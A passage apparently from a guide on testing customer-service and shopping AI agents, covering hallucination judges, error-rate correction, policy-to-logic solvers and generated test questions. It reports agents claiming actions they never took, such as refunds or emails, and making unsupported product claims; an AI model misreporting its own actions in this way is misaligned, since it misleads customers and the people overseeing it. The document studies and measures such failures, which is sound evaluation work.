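Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and also judged the attributes. To test how much the choice of judge mattered, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde had GPT-5.4 rescore two agents' conversations. For the 279 conversations that both judges scored, the average H was 0.903 with Claude and 0.851 with GPT-5.4. The violation rate was therefore 9.7 per cent with Claude and 14.9 per cent with GPT-5.4, although both judged the same answers.

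The difference of 0.052 is larger than the range among the six better models, which score from 0.95 to 0.97, so it would be unwise to rank those six by H. The fourfold gap in attribute claims is much larger and probably does not depend on the judge, though the second scoring included only one of the two models with high rates.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde read some of the conversations on which the judges disagreed most and found that GPT-5.4 was stricter about unsupported attributes. They did not compare either judge with human labels, so we can't tell which was more accurate. A seller could find out for its own products by having staff label a few hundred attribute claims and comparing those labels with each judge's.

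The hallucination check cost about $18 per model, or roughly 12 cents a conversation. By comparison, Min and colleagues had paid people about $4 to check one short biography.

### What a cart or a transcript can settle

Many tests keep only the final result or the conversation. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde compared which questions can be answered with each of four sets of evidence. In the table, "program" means fixed rules are enough, and "both" means a model first picks something out of the text and a program then checks it. "Guess" means the evidence needed for a proper check is missing, and a dash means the question can't be attempted.

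| Question | Final cart and shopping list | Transcript with tool calls | Transcript, catalogue and shopping list | Full simulation record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cart match the shopping list? | Program | Guess | Program | Program |
| Did the agent do what it claimed? | — | Both | Both | Both |
| Are the price, stock and total right? | — | Guess | Both | Both |
| Does the catalogue support the description? | — | Guess | Model | Model |
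| Did the search find what the customer had asked for so far? | — | Guess | Guess | Program |

Readers can find phantom actions in this transcript only because it includes the tool calls. From the messages alone, they would have to guess whether the agent had really issued the refund or sent the email it claimed.

The table shows which evidence each question requires. It does not measure how often a judge with only a transcript would be wrong, and such a judge might do quite well when the tool results are detailed. But a seller already has the catalogue and can keep the tool calls, so there is little reason to have a judge assess prices without them. The last column is available only in a simulation, because a seller doesn't know in advance what real customers will ask for or when.

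### Fixed prices and a helpful customer

Prices and stock in the simulated shop never change, so the test can't catch an agent quoting an old price, such as the 169 euros listed for the label printer on the outdated web page. To cover this case, a seller could change some catalogue prices during the test and leave the old ones on a web page that the agent can search.

The shop also has no rules on returns or delivery, so an answer such as "you can return the printer within 30 days" could not be checked against any catalogue row. Checking it against policy text requires the methods in the next section.

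The simulated customer is more helpful than many real ones, because it sometimes gave the product's exact name after a failed search, which made the next search easy. Even with this help, 29 to 43 per cent of the relevant searches returned none of the products the customer still needed. Every search returned something, so the agent always had other products to describe.

### Do stronger agents make the same errors?

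None of the eight models was among the strongest available, but Li and colleagues tested some stronger ones on 291 shopping tasks. A program recalculated every price, discount and total from the agent's proposed basket, and a judge compared the agent's figures with the program's. An answer failed if any amount was missing or wrong.

| Model | All amounts right, with extended reasoning | All amounts right, without |
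|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 61.5% | 81.1% |

In the simulated shop, about 4 per cent of Qwen3.6 27B's numerical claims were wrong, but in the other study it failed on 19 to 39 per cent of answers. The difference is probably mainly due to the marking, since each answer in that study contains many amounts and omissions count as failures. Extended reasoning made this model worse, apparently because it did more arithmetic without the calculator, which it used 1.2 times per task instead of 4.2. A seller can avoid such errors by having the shop's own software calculate the total and letting the agent only report it.

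Judging amounts was also much more reliable than judging attributes. Li and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 113 of 114 decisions, although these came from only 30 answers by one model. The judge was given the correct amounts and only had to find them in the text.

Dai and colleagues tested even newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 169 requests drawn from real shopping conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol met 95.9 per cent of the basic requirements and Claude Opus 5 met 89 per cent. Across all ten models, unsupported product claims were the most common failure, at 30.8 per cent, while unsupported facts about the transaction made up 5.5 per cent. Judging by their lower scores, three open-weight Qwen3.5 models probably accounted for more than half of these failures, but every model made some unsupported product claims. Stronger models thus seem to make fewer errors,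 with a similar share of them about product descriptions.

The second most common failure, at 22.1 per cent, was promising without good reason that a product would suit the customer. Suppose the agent recommends the label printer for a customer's cold store. The catalogue may list the printer's lowest operating temperature, but the tester also needs to know how cold the store is. If the customer never mentioned it, the agent should have asked.

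## Checking answers against FAQ and policy text: HalluDetect and other model judges

The simulated shop had no rules on returns, but real customers ask about them, and companies write such rules as prose. Suppose the printer seller's FAQ contains this entry:

> Can I send something back? You can return goods within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. We do not take back opened goods unless they are faulty.

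A program can find "30 days" in both the entry and an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The period applies only to unopened goods, except when the goods are faulty. An answer may also reword the rule. "Four weeks" is two days too short, "a month" is sometimes a day too long, and "once you've broken the seal" presumably means the same as "opened". The entry doesn't mention who pays for return postage, so it can't be used to check an answer about postage. A model judge can read such text, but it also makes mistakes, which a seller has to measure.

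### A returns question in three steps

A business customer writes that a label printer delivered twelve days ago works well but is too big for the counter, and asks whether they can return it. The agent replies: "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery, and it's fine that you've unpacked it. We'll refund the full price and pay the return postage."

The tester first finds the entry that governs the question. It is safer to do this when writing the test than to rely on the entry the agent retrieved, which may be the wrong one, such as the entry on guarantee claims. It also helps to give the judge only the relevant rules. *LPG* (2026) examined models that judge text against written policies and found that reordering the rules changed accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points in models that answer without reasoning first.

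Next, a model splits the reply into claims, as in the simulated shop. With policy text, it must keep each condition with its claim, because "you can return goods" is a different rule from "you can return goods within 30 days". The judge then decides whether the entry supports, contradicts or does not cover each claim.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The return period is 30 days from delivery | Supported | The entry gives the same period |
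| The customer can return the printer although it is open | Contradicted | The printer works, so the exception for faulty goods does not apply |
| A return earns a full refund | Supported | The entry promises one |
| The seller pays the return postage | Not covered | The entry does not mention postage |

Two of the four claims match the entry, but the reply gets the customer's only question wrong. The judge therefore needs the question as well as the claims, and it has to infer from "works well" that someone has opened the box. A tester should record separately whether the "yes" at the start of the reply is right.

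### How HalluDetect reads a conversation

Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, built a judge for chatbots that advise Indian consumers on complaints, for example against a bank or an airline. The chatbots retrieve the four passages most similar to the question from a collection of legal texts. For each reply, HalluDetect works through these steps:

1. It retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot did, so that a true statement is less likely to look unsupported.
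2. It summarises the earlier conversation.
3. It lists every statement in the reply that seems to lack support or to contradict the evidence, with a reason.
4. It scores each of these from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4.

In one conversation, a customer asked about consumer courts in the state of Tripura. The chatbot named a state commission in Agartala, gave two phone numbers and offered further help. HalluDetect listed all three because none appeared in the retrieved passages. It scored the commission 4 and the phone numbers 5, but scored the offer of help 1 and dropped it. The commission may well exist, but HalluDetect treats the retrieved passages as the ground truth, so it measures only whether a reply is faithful to them.

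The severity score prevents many pointless warnings, but it also lets the model decide which errors matter, and the company should decide that. A judge might score "four weeks" instead of 30 days as a trivial error, but it would matter to a customer who wants to return a printer on day 29. The company could list the fields that always count, such as deadlines and fees, and let the model grade only the rest.

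### Finding most errors, with many false alarms

Legal experts from the National Law School of India held 115 conversations with the simplest of the chatbots, averaging about seven turns each. Reviewers then marked each of the detector's flags as right or wrong and noted any hallucinations it had missed. Three measures summarise the result:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = hallucinations found / all hallucinations

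F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and its F1 suffers accordingly.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |

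The best version of HalluDetect, with an F1 of 68.92 per cent, found nearly all the hallucinations, but almost half of its flags were false alarms. About seven in ten flags from the two existing detectors were wrong. Those detectors were designed for single questions and answers, and they wrongly flagged polite offers, follow-up questions and common-sense remarks as invented facts. In a conversation about an injury at a tattoo parlour, LettuceDetect flagged the chatbot's question about whether the customer had any evidence.

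The recall figures may be too high. The paper gives two accounts of the labelling, and in one the annotators used HalluDetect to mark the conversations. People who start from a detector's list can easily overlook errors that the detector missed.

Some of HalluDetect's mistakes could be avoided by checking other records as well as the reference text. It flagged an email address in a draft letter because no legal text contained it, although the customer had supplied it earlier in the conversation. It also passed a false street address for an Air India office in Bangalore. An ordinary program could have prevented both mistakes by looking for the email address in the customer's messages and the street address in a list of offices.

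HalluDetect processes about two and a half times as much text as the chatbot, which is acceptable for tests before release but slow during a live conversation.

### Five ways to build the chatbot

Anaokar and colleagues also used HalluDetect to compare five designs of the chatbot, with another model playing the customer.

| Design | What it adds | Hallucinations per reply | Conversations with at least one |
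|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Nothing | 0.82 | 60% |
| Prompt-engineered | An instruction to keep to the retrieved text | 0.77 | 63% |
| EditorBot | An extra model call that corrects the draft | 0.45 | 57% |
| FactChecker | A check of each claim, then a rewrite | 0.59 | 50% |
| AgentBot | Separate roles, such as a paralegal who finds documents and a lawyer who analyses them | 0.42 | 47% |

The instruction alone made no clear difference. It slightly lowered the average over all replies, but raised it when each conversation had equal weight. Correcting the draft or dividing the work seems to help more, though the evidence is thin. The percentages in the last column fit 30 conversations per design, which would mean AgentBot's better result was 14 conversations, against 18 for the plain version.

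The scores also depend on the detector that produced them. If an editing step removes the kind of sentence that HalluDetect tends to flag, the chatbot will score better even if some of those sentences were true. A seller that corrects drafts with one model should have people, or at least a different model, judge the corrected answers.

### How well 2026 models detect errors

HalluDetect ran on small models from 2024. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models as judges, most of them newer, on two tasks. For the first, they changed names, numbers or details in factual passages, and the judge had to spot the change from its own knowledge. For the second, they altered logs of agents at work, for instance so that an agent misread what a tool had returned. An FAQ check is more like the second task, because the judge has the evidence in front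 of it.

| Judge | Facts, English | Agent logs, English | Agent logs, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 52.8% | 49.9% |

Half the examples contain an error, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge of facts, did much worse on logs than on facts, although the logs required no outside knowledge. No judge scored above 72.4 per cent on logs in either language, probably because a judge has to keep track of a long record and compare distant parts of it. Newer models may do better, but sellers should not assume that a model judge will notice a mismatch just because both texts are in its prompt.

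The judges could also answer "uncertain", which earned half a point, so the scores of some judges understate how accurate their definite answers were. On English facts, GPT-5 Mini scored 65.3 per cent but answered "uncertain" on 55.6 per cent of the examples. Those answers contributed 27.8 points. The other 37.5 came from the remaining 44.4 per cent of examples, so about 84 per cent of its definite answers were right. The same calculation gives about 92 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can send the uncertain cases to staff. On agent logs, the judges almost never answered "uncertain", so this would have helped very little there.

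Three remedies helped in part. Reasoning before the verdict improved the average results of five Qwen3 models on altered facts. One model missed an error at first, but when it reasoned, it recalled that Samsung's televisions run on Tizen, not LG's webOS. Web search results generally helped more than reasoning, which suggests that a seller should give the judge the right record before paying for a more capable model. Training on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples raised scores on similar material but lowered them on English text and agent logs from other tests, so a seller that trains a judge on artificial errors should also test it on real ones.

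### Checking names and numbers one by one

A judge that reads a whole answer can miss a single wrong name or date in an otherwise accurate paragraph. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check each name, number and noun phrase separately. For each one, the method finds the most relevant piece of the retrieved text and measures how well the wording, the meaning and any numbers agree. If N(s) is the set of numbers in the phrase and N(e) the set in the evidence, the agreement between numbers is

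Con = |N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|

Con is 1 when the answer is "30 days" and the evidence is the first sentence of the returns entry. If the evidence also included a 24-month guarantee, Con would fall to 1/2 even though the answer was still right, so the method works best with short pieces of evidence.

It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the best piece of evidence or all punctuation. A match based on real support should remain after these changes, while one based on a chance overlap of words often won't. The researchers used the scores to train a small model that marks unsupported phrases.

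With Llama 2 13B, an old open model, the method averaged an AUROC of 87.6 per cent on three datasets (guessing gives 50), compared with 84.2 for the best earlier method. It scored 86.7 per cent on questions about car manuals, the dataset closest to product support. With Qwen2.5 7B, it scored slightly below the earlier method on that dataset, so the advantage is modest.

This approach is better at catching wrong figures than wrong rules. The answer "We take back opened goods within 30 days" mentions the same goods and number as the FAQ entry, and is false only because it leaves out "not". The method searches for contradictions, but it uses simple patterns that may miss this one. Jia and colleagues also note that the check depends on the retrieved text, so outdated pages are a problem for it, as they are for any test of faithfulness.

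### From flagged answers to an error rate

Suppose a judge reads 2,000 answers, of which 100 (5 per cent) are wrong. Its sensitivity (also called recall), the share of wrong answers that it flags, is 80 per cent, so it flags 80 of them. Its specificity, the share of correct answers that it passes, is 95 per cent, so it also flags 95 of the 1,900 correct answers. Only 80 of its 175 flags (46 per cent) are right, and a seller that treated the share of answers flagged as the error rate would report 8.75 per cent instead of 5.

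The seller can correct this. If p is the true share of wrong answers and q the flagged share, then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the errors that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, p = (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Its formula gives the share of correct answers instead of wrong ones, so the two rates swap places.

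Without the correction, this judge overstates the error rate when fewer than 20 per cent of answers are wrong and understates it when more are. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the seller reduces the true error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, the share of answers flagged falls only from 8.75 to 6.5 per cent.

To use the formula, the seller must first estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on answers that people have also labelled. Any uncertainty in these estimates carries over to p. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, labelling 100 wrong and 100 correct answers in this example would give a 95 per cent interval for p of 0 to about 11 per cent, which is almost useless. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because nearly all the answers are correct. Labelling 1,000 correct answers instead of 100 narrows the interval to roughly 3 to 7 per cent.

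If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and the seller ignored the judge, the interval would be about 2 to 8 per cent. So for a single estimate of a low error rate, using 200 human labels directly gives a more precise result than using them to correct this judge. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they examined would have given a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier test. A judge is still useful for finding individual wrong answers among thousands, and the labels may also be useful for later releases.

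### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better the judge is than chance. If it is zero, the judge flags right and wrong answers equally often, and the flagged share contains no information about p. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore assumes it is not zero. A small value is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. The formula can also give a negative rate. If the example judge flagged 4 per cent of answers, p would be −1.3 per cent, probably because chance produced fewer false alarms than usual or the specificity estimate is too low.

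A less obvious mistake is to measure the judge on one agent and apply the result to another. Suppose two agents both get 5 per cent of answers wrong, but the second writes longer replies and the judge's specificity on them is only 90 per cent. The judge flags 13.5 per cent of the second agent's answers. If the seller corrects that figure using the specificity measured on the first agent, the estimated error rate is 11.3 per cent, and the second agent appears more than twice as bad as the first.

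Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and one judge's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the comparison ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates were more similar for the two models, and the correction worked relatively well.

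Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing any error rates. Alternatively, people can find the error rate in a random sample of one agent's answers, then adjust it for the difference in the judge's flags between that sample and the full test. This adjustment was more stable in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs new human labels for each agent. A seller comparing two versions of an agent should therefore label some answers from both.

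### Turning the policy into logical rules

A different approach is to translate the policy into logic once, have people check the translation, and let a program do the reasoning. Amazon's cloud division released such a service, described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), in August 2025. Language models turn a policy document into variables and if-then rules. For the returns entry, a first attempt might produce these two:

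- If the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, the goods are returnable.
- If the goods are open and not faulty, they are not returnable.

Several models independently translate the customer's question and the answer into the same variables. The question supplies the premises, such as "12 days since delivery", and the answer supplies the claim, such as "returnable". A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the premises and the claim against the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists the possible results.

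With the two rules above, an opened printer that works is both returnable and not returnable after twelve days. The solver reports this case as "impossible" and names the rules that conflict. Someone must then add "and the goods are unopened or faulty" to the first rule. After that correction, the results for a printer that arrived twelve days ago are:

| Customer's premises | Claim in the answer | Result |
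|---|---|---|
| The box is unopened | The customer can return it | Valid: the claim follows from the rules |
| The box is open and the printer works | The customer can return it | Invalid: the claim contradicts a rule |
| Nothing about the box | The customer can return it | Satisfiable: the claim may be true or false |
| The box is unopened | The seller pays the postage | No translation: the policy has no variable for postage |

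The third result is especially useful because an ordinary judge might pass the answer. It doesn't contradict the FAQ, but the agent should have asked about the box. The solver also gives one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false, which shows the developer what is missing.

Solvers are also better than language models at combining several rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* gives the example of a pensioner with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. The ticket costs $35.75 with the full senior discount. If the pensioner buys credits at 60 cents on the dollar, the total falls to $35.34, even though using credits reduces the discount. The solver found this, while two older Claude models accepted the wrong answer that $35.40 was not enough.

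### What the 99 per cent means

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The closest figure in the paper by An and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon, is 99.4 per cent, but this is only the share of decisions in which the AWS service did not approve an answer it should have rejected. They tested the service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, and it wrongly approved an answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent on this measure.

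| Checker | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Faulty share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agreeing | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Three model judges agreeing | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

The service approved only about one correct answer in seven. A third of the answers in the test were faulty, many more than a decent agent would produce. If 5 per cent were faulty and the approval rates for correct and faulty answers stayed the same, about 0.6 per cent of the answers approved by the service would be faulty, compared with 0.8 per cent for the single Claude judge. The service would leave 86 per cent of answers unapproved, compared with 47 per cent for the judge. The gain in reliability is small given how many more answers would go unapproved, at least with rules that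 no one has reviewed.

For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers that the service approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and cut the number of faulty answers it approved from two to none, out of 18. These figures may overstate the improvement, because about two-thirds of the test questions had been used in the review. Exceptions were a recurring problem. The policy first refuses refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them in special circumstances. The automatic translation had turned both into absolute rules, so the case of a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding produced an "impossible" result, as the opened printer had.

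The service can also help repair answers. In a test on policies from six businesses, a language model rewrote rejected answers using the solver's explanations, and the share that the service approved rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds. The same service both supplied the explanations and checked the rewrites, so this does not prove that all the new answers were right.

For a seller testing before release, "invalid" and "satisfiable" results are worth reading because they identify a rule or a missing fact. Treating every result other than "valid" as an error would make the real mistakes hard to find. The service accepts only US English, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, and a "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer for which the policy has variables. If the agent says that the customer can return an unopened printer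 with free postage, the service may approve the claim about the return without checking the one about postage.

### Why prose resists translation

Some policies are too vague to turn into checking programs. *interwhen* (2026), which translates policies into such programs, gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". A rule that a refund for a cancelled order must go back to the original payment method is much easier to translate. A seller could use a solver for definite rules and leave the vague ones to a model judge or a person.

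Even rules that look definite can have several readings. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates written specifications into logic. Its developers found so many ambiguities and inconsistencies in the standard test sets that they removed 48 per cent of the examples. For driving law, the main obstacle was that the logic had no term for something the law mentions, as with postage in the returns policy.

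In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a check that needs no answer key. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and then into logic again, and a program tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, one of the translations is wrong. If they are, the translation is probably faithful, although the check would miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. Staff who know the policy can read the intermediate English version without learning any logic.

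When a policy is ambiguous, only the company can decide what it means. Reviewers of the Ryanair policy could not tell whether passengers who took a flight that left five hours late were entitled to a refund. The printer seller's two sentences have a similar gap, because they don't specify whether the customer must post the printer within 30 days or the seller must receive it by then. If the agent tells a customer on day 29 that there is still time to post it, neither a judge nor a solver can mark that answer until the returns department decides which deadline applies.

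## Turning catalogue rows and FAQ entries into test questions

Once the returns department has chosen a deadline, the printer seller can use that deadline as the expected answer in a test. The seller still needs questions, and a catalogue with thousands of rows requires more than staff can write by hand. Language models can write them from the seller's own records, but it is hard to get questions that have only one right answer and that a customer might really ask.

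### How RAG-TESTER writes and marks its questions

*RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that tests a retrieval-based agent with questions written from documents. The tester chooses how many questions to generate from each document, and the tool splits the document into that many sections and uses each one once, so that the questions don't cluster in a few paragraphs. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, writes each question along with the expected answer, a supporting quotation and a list of keywords. The agent answers the question, and the same model compares its reply with the expected answer.

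The tool has prompts for four types of question:

- Coverage questions draw on parts of the document that the other questions have left out.
- Difficult-passage questions concern the sections that score lowest on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of sentences and words.
- Synthesis questions combine facts from two or more sections.
- Rejection questions ask for something that the document doesn't contain, so the agent should say that it lacks the information.

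Reading-ease scores are a poor way to find rules that an agent may get wrong. "We do not take back opened goods unless they are faulty" scores about 88 out of 100, which counts as easy, yet an agent may well get the exception wrong. A seller would do better to look for sentences with words such as "unless", "only" or "except".

Rejection questions need adapting too. RAG-TESTER either has a model invent a question on any subject or takes one from a different document. In one example, the agent had a document on flood protection and was asked for the main functions of the human respiratory system. No printer customer would ask that, so a question about a missing specification would be a better test. Taking a question from another document works in the experiment because the agent can search only one document at a time. A seller's agent usually searches all of its documents, so it may find the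 answer.

Maiztegui and colleagues also instruct the model to avoid yes-or-no questions. But customers ask many of these, and the MyCity chatbot failed on one about rental assistance. A seller should keep them in the test and require each answer to state the relevant condition as well as "yes" or "no".

The judge rates each answer's faithfulness, relevance, completeness, clarity and use of keywords as 1 (true), 0.5 (partially true) or 0 (false). An answer passes if its average rating is at least 0.5 and its faithfulness rating is not 0.

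This rule is too lenient for a shop. Suppose the expected answer is "189 euros, with a 24-month guarantee", and the agent gives the right price but a 12-month guarantee. The judge might rate the answer as fully relevant and clear, and as partially meeting the other three criteria. The average would then be (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7, and the answer would pass despite the wrong guarantee period. Scoring each claim separately, as in the simulated shop, avoids this.

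### What 72,000 runs found

Maiztegui and colleagues generated 50 questions for each of 60 documents and tested 24 combinations of language model and embedding model on all 3,000. Of the 72,000 answers, 21,633 (30 per cent) failed. The best combination, GPT-4.1 Mini with OpenAI's larger embedding model, failed 16.9 per cent of the time. All the models were small or old, so current agents would probably do better.

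A simpler generator, which ignored coverage and difficulty and wrote no rejection questions, found 20,293 failures. The full method found 6.6 per cent more, and on OpenAI's models it found 24.5 per cent more (8,880 against 7,132). The paper reports the OpenAI difference as 19.68 per cent because it divides by the larger number.

The choice of documents mattered much more. Half came from the internet, and GPT-5 Nano wrote the other half. Agents failed 37 per cent of questions on the real documents and 23 per cent on the generated ones, perhaps because real documents have messier layouts and more specialised vocabulary. A seller should therefore test with its own web pages and FAQ, including any that are badly formatted.

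Some of the failures were not the agent's fault. One question asked for "the key financial figures" of New Mexico's conservation programmes, which could reasonably be answered in several ways. The test accepted only the total investment and the funding for one programme. The agent instead gave the amounts spent on livestock water and clearing brush, and at least the first of these was in the text it had retrieved.

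To estimate how many of the failures were real, Maiztegui and colleagues had four larger models vote on 382 of them, drawn from both generators. The models confirmed 308 (80.6 per cent), and people looked only at the six cases where the vote was unclear. At that rate, about 17,400 of the 21,633 failures would be real. Nobody checked the answers that passed, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

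### Twelve questions from one printer and one FAQ entry

Suppose the catalogue row for the LP-200 label printer lists a USB connection, a price of 189 euros before tax and a 24-month guarantee, but has an empty Bluetooth field. A second row lists the network version at 219 euros. The FAQ entry is the returns rule from the previous section. The seller can write six types of question from each source.

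| Type | Question from the catalogue | Expected answer | Question from the FAQ | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | What does the USB version of the LP-200 cost? | 189 euros before tax | How long do I have to return something? | 30 days from delivery, if it is unopened or faulty |
| Paraphrase | how much for the lp200 usb one | 189 euros before tax | changed my mind after 3 weeks, too late to send it back? | No, as long as the box is unopened |
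| Comparison | How much more is the network version? | 30 euros before tax | Does it matter whether I've opened the box? | Yes, opened goods can come back only if they are faulty |
| Calculation | What do twelve USB versions cost? | 2,268 euros before tax | It arrived on 3 December. When does the return period end? | 2 January |
| False premise | When does the 36-month guarantee end if I buy today? | The guarantee lasts only 24 months | Since you take back opened goods, do I need the original box? | The seller takes back opened goods only if they are faulty |
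| Absent answer | Does the LP-200 have Bluetooth? | The seller has no information on this | Who pays the return postage? | The returns policy doesn't say |

A program can write most of the catalogue questions by filling in templates such as "What does [product] cost?" It should look up the expected answer when the test runs, so that a price change doesn't make right answers fail. *ShopGym* (2026) has a model write tasks for shopping agents from a shop's product files, but requires exact product titles and real variants. Without such a rule, the model could ask for a printer in a colour it isn't sold in, and the test would accidentally contain a false premise.

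Writing paraphrases requires a language model, which should be instructed to keep the messages short. *PQR* (2026), a method for finding questions that make shopping agents fail, limits some of its questions to two to fifteen words and bans product codes and jargon. But shortening a question may change its meaning. "How much is the label printer?", for example, could refer to either version of the printer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) calls this underspecified intent and lists it among six situations in which a model should hold back from answering. Another is a question of opinion, such as whether the LP-200 is the nicest printer in the shop.

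*RefusalBench* (2025) describes several ways to write questions with false premises. One is to ask for details of a product that was never released, such as the price of an "LP-300". A seller that adds a safeguard against such questions should also rerun its ordinary test questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that an unreliable check for false premises makes answers to other questions worse.

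People still have to review the questions, as they do in *ShoppingComp* (2025), which turns product attributes into shopping questions. *ShoppingComp* also includes questions written by experts about needs that are hard to read off a list of attributes, such as durability. For the printer seller, the most important check is whether an "absent" answer is really absent. For example, information about who pays the return postage might be on a delivery page, and an agent that found it there would be right to answer.

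### Questions that the sources cannot answer

An ordinary accuracy score gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so an agent that always guesses can outscore one that declines to answer when it should. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested for such guessing in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* with "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are missing from the documents the agent can search. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products they tested.

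One study started with 1,000 short factual questions and collected one web document for each. A check found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. The study kept these 18 cases as canaries and asked every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials for each system.

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining scores 0. An answer to a canary also loses 4 points, even if it is true, because the documents can't have supplied it. If an agent is right with probability p and a wrong answer costs k points, its expected score for answering is

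p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k / (k + 1). With k = 4, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. A seller that thinks a wrong price does nine times as much harm as a right price does good could set k to 9, which raises the threshold to 90 per cent.

| System | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Canaries answered | Average score |
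|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with retrieval | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini, with retrieval | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4, no retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable | −1.933 |

The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, and Gemini would have come first on ordinary accuracy. But Gemini answered 53 of the 54 canary trials, and 20 of those answers were false. OpenAI's system answered 12 of the trials and CustomGPT.ai's answered nine. With only 18 canaries, that difference is too small to rank one above the other.

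The systems did not receive the same prompts. The prompts for OpenAI's and Google's systems included an instruction to rely on the documents and a sentence to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai's product did not receive this instruction because its platform doesn't accept one with each request. Do Rosario and colleagues discovered this afterwards and point out that their product still declined most often. But because the comparison is between products as configured, it can't show which underlying model is more cautious. The Google system also ran a Flash model with minimal reasoning instead of the company's Pro model.

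CustomGPT.ai's cautious product declined about one in ten questions that its documents could answer, and in most of these cases its search had returned nothing. A seller that tests only with canaries would miss these unnecessary refusals, so it has to report both figures.

The canaries from do Rosario and colleagues covered public facts, which a model may know from its training. The researchers expect more false answers on private information but did not test this. The printer seller could test it by removing an FAQ entry, such as the one on delivery times, and any other page with the same information from a test copy of the agent's sources. Because the seller knows the real delivery times, it can tell a lucky guess from a false promise.

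### Turning business rules into conversations

A single question can show whether an agent knows the returns rule, but not whether it will follow the rule when a customer pushes for an exception. *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests each of an agent's business rules in a conversation. The method extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and uses a language model to suggest others that a business in that field would expect.

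The method then splits each rule into separate situations. Let d be the number of days since delivery, u mean that the goods are unopened and f that they are faulty. The seller accepts a return if

(d ≤ 30) and (u or f)

and refuses it if

(d > 30) or (not u and not f)

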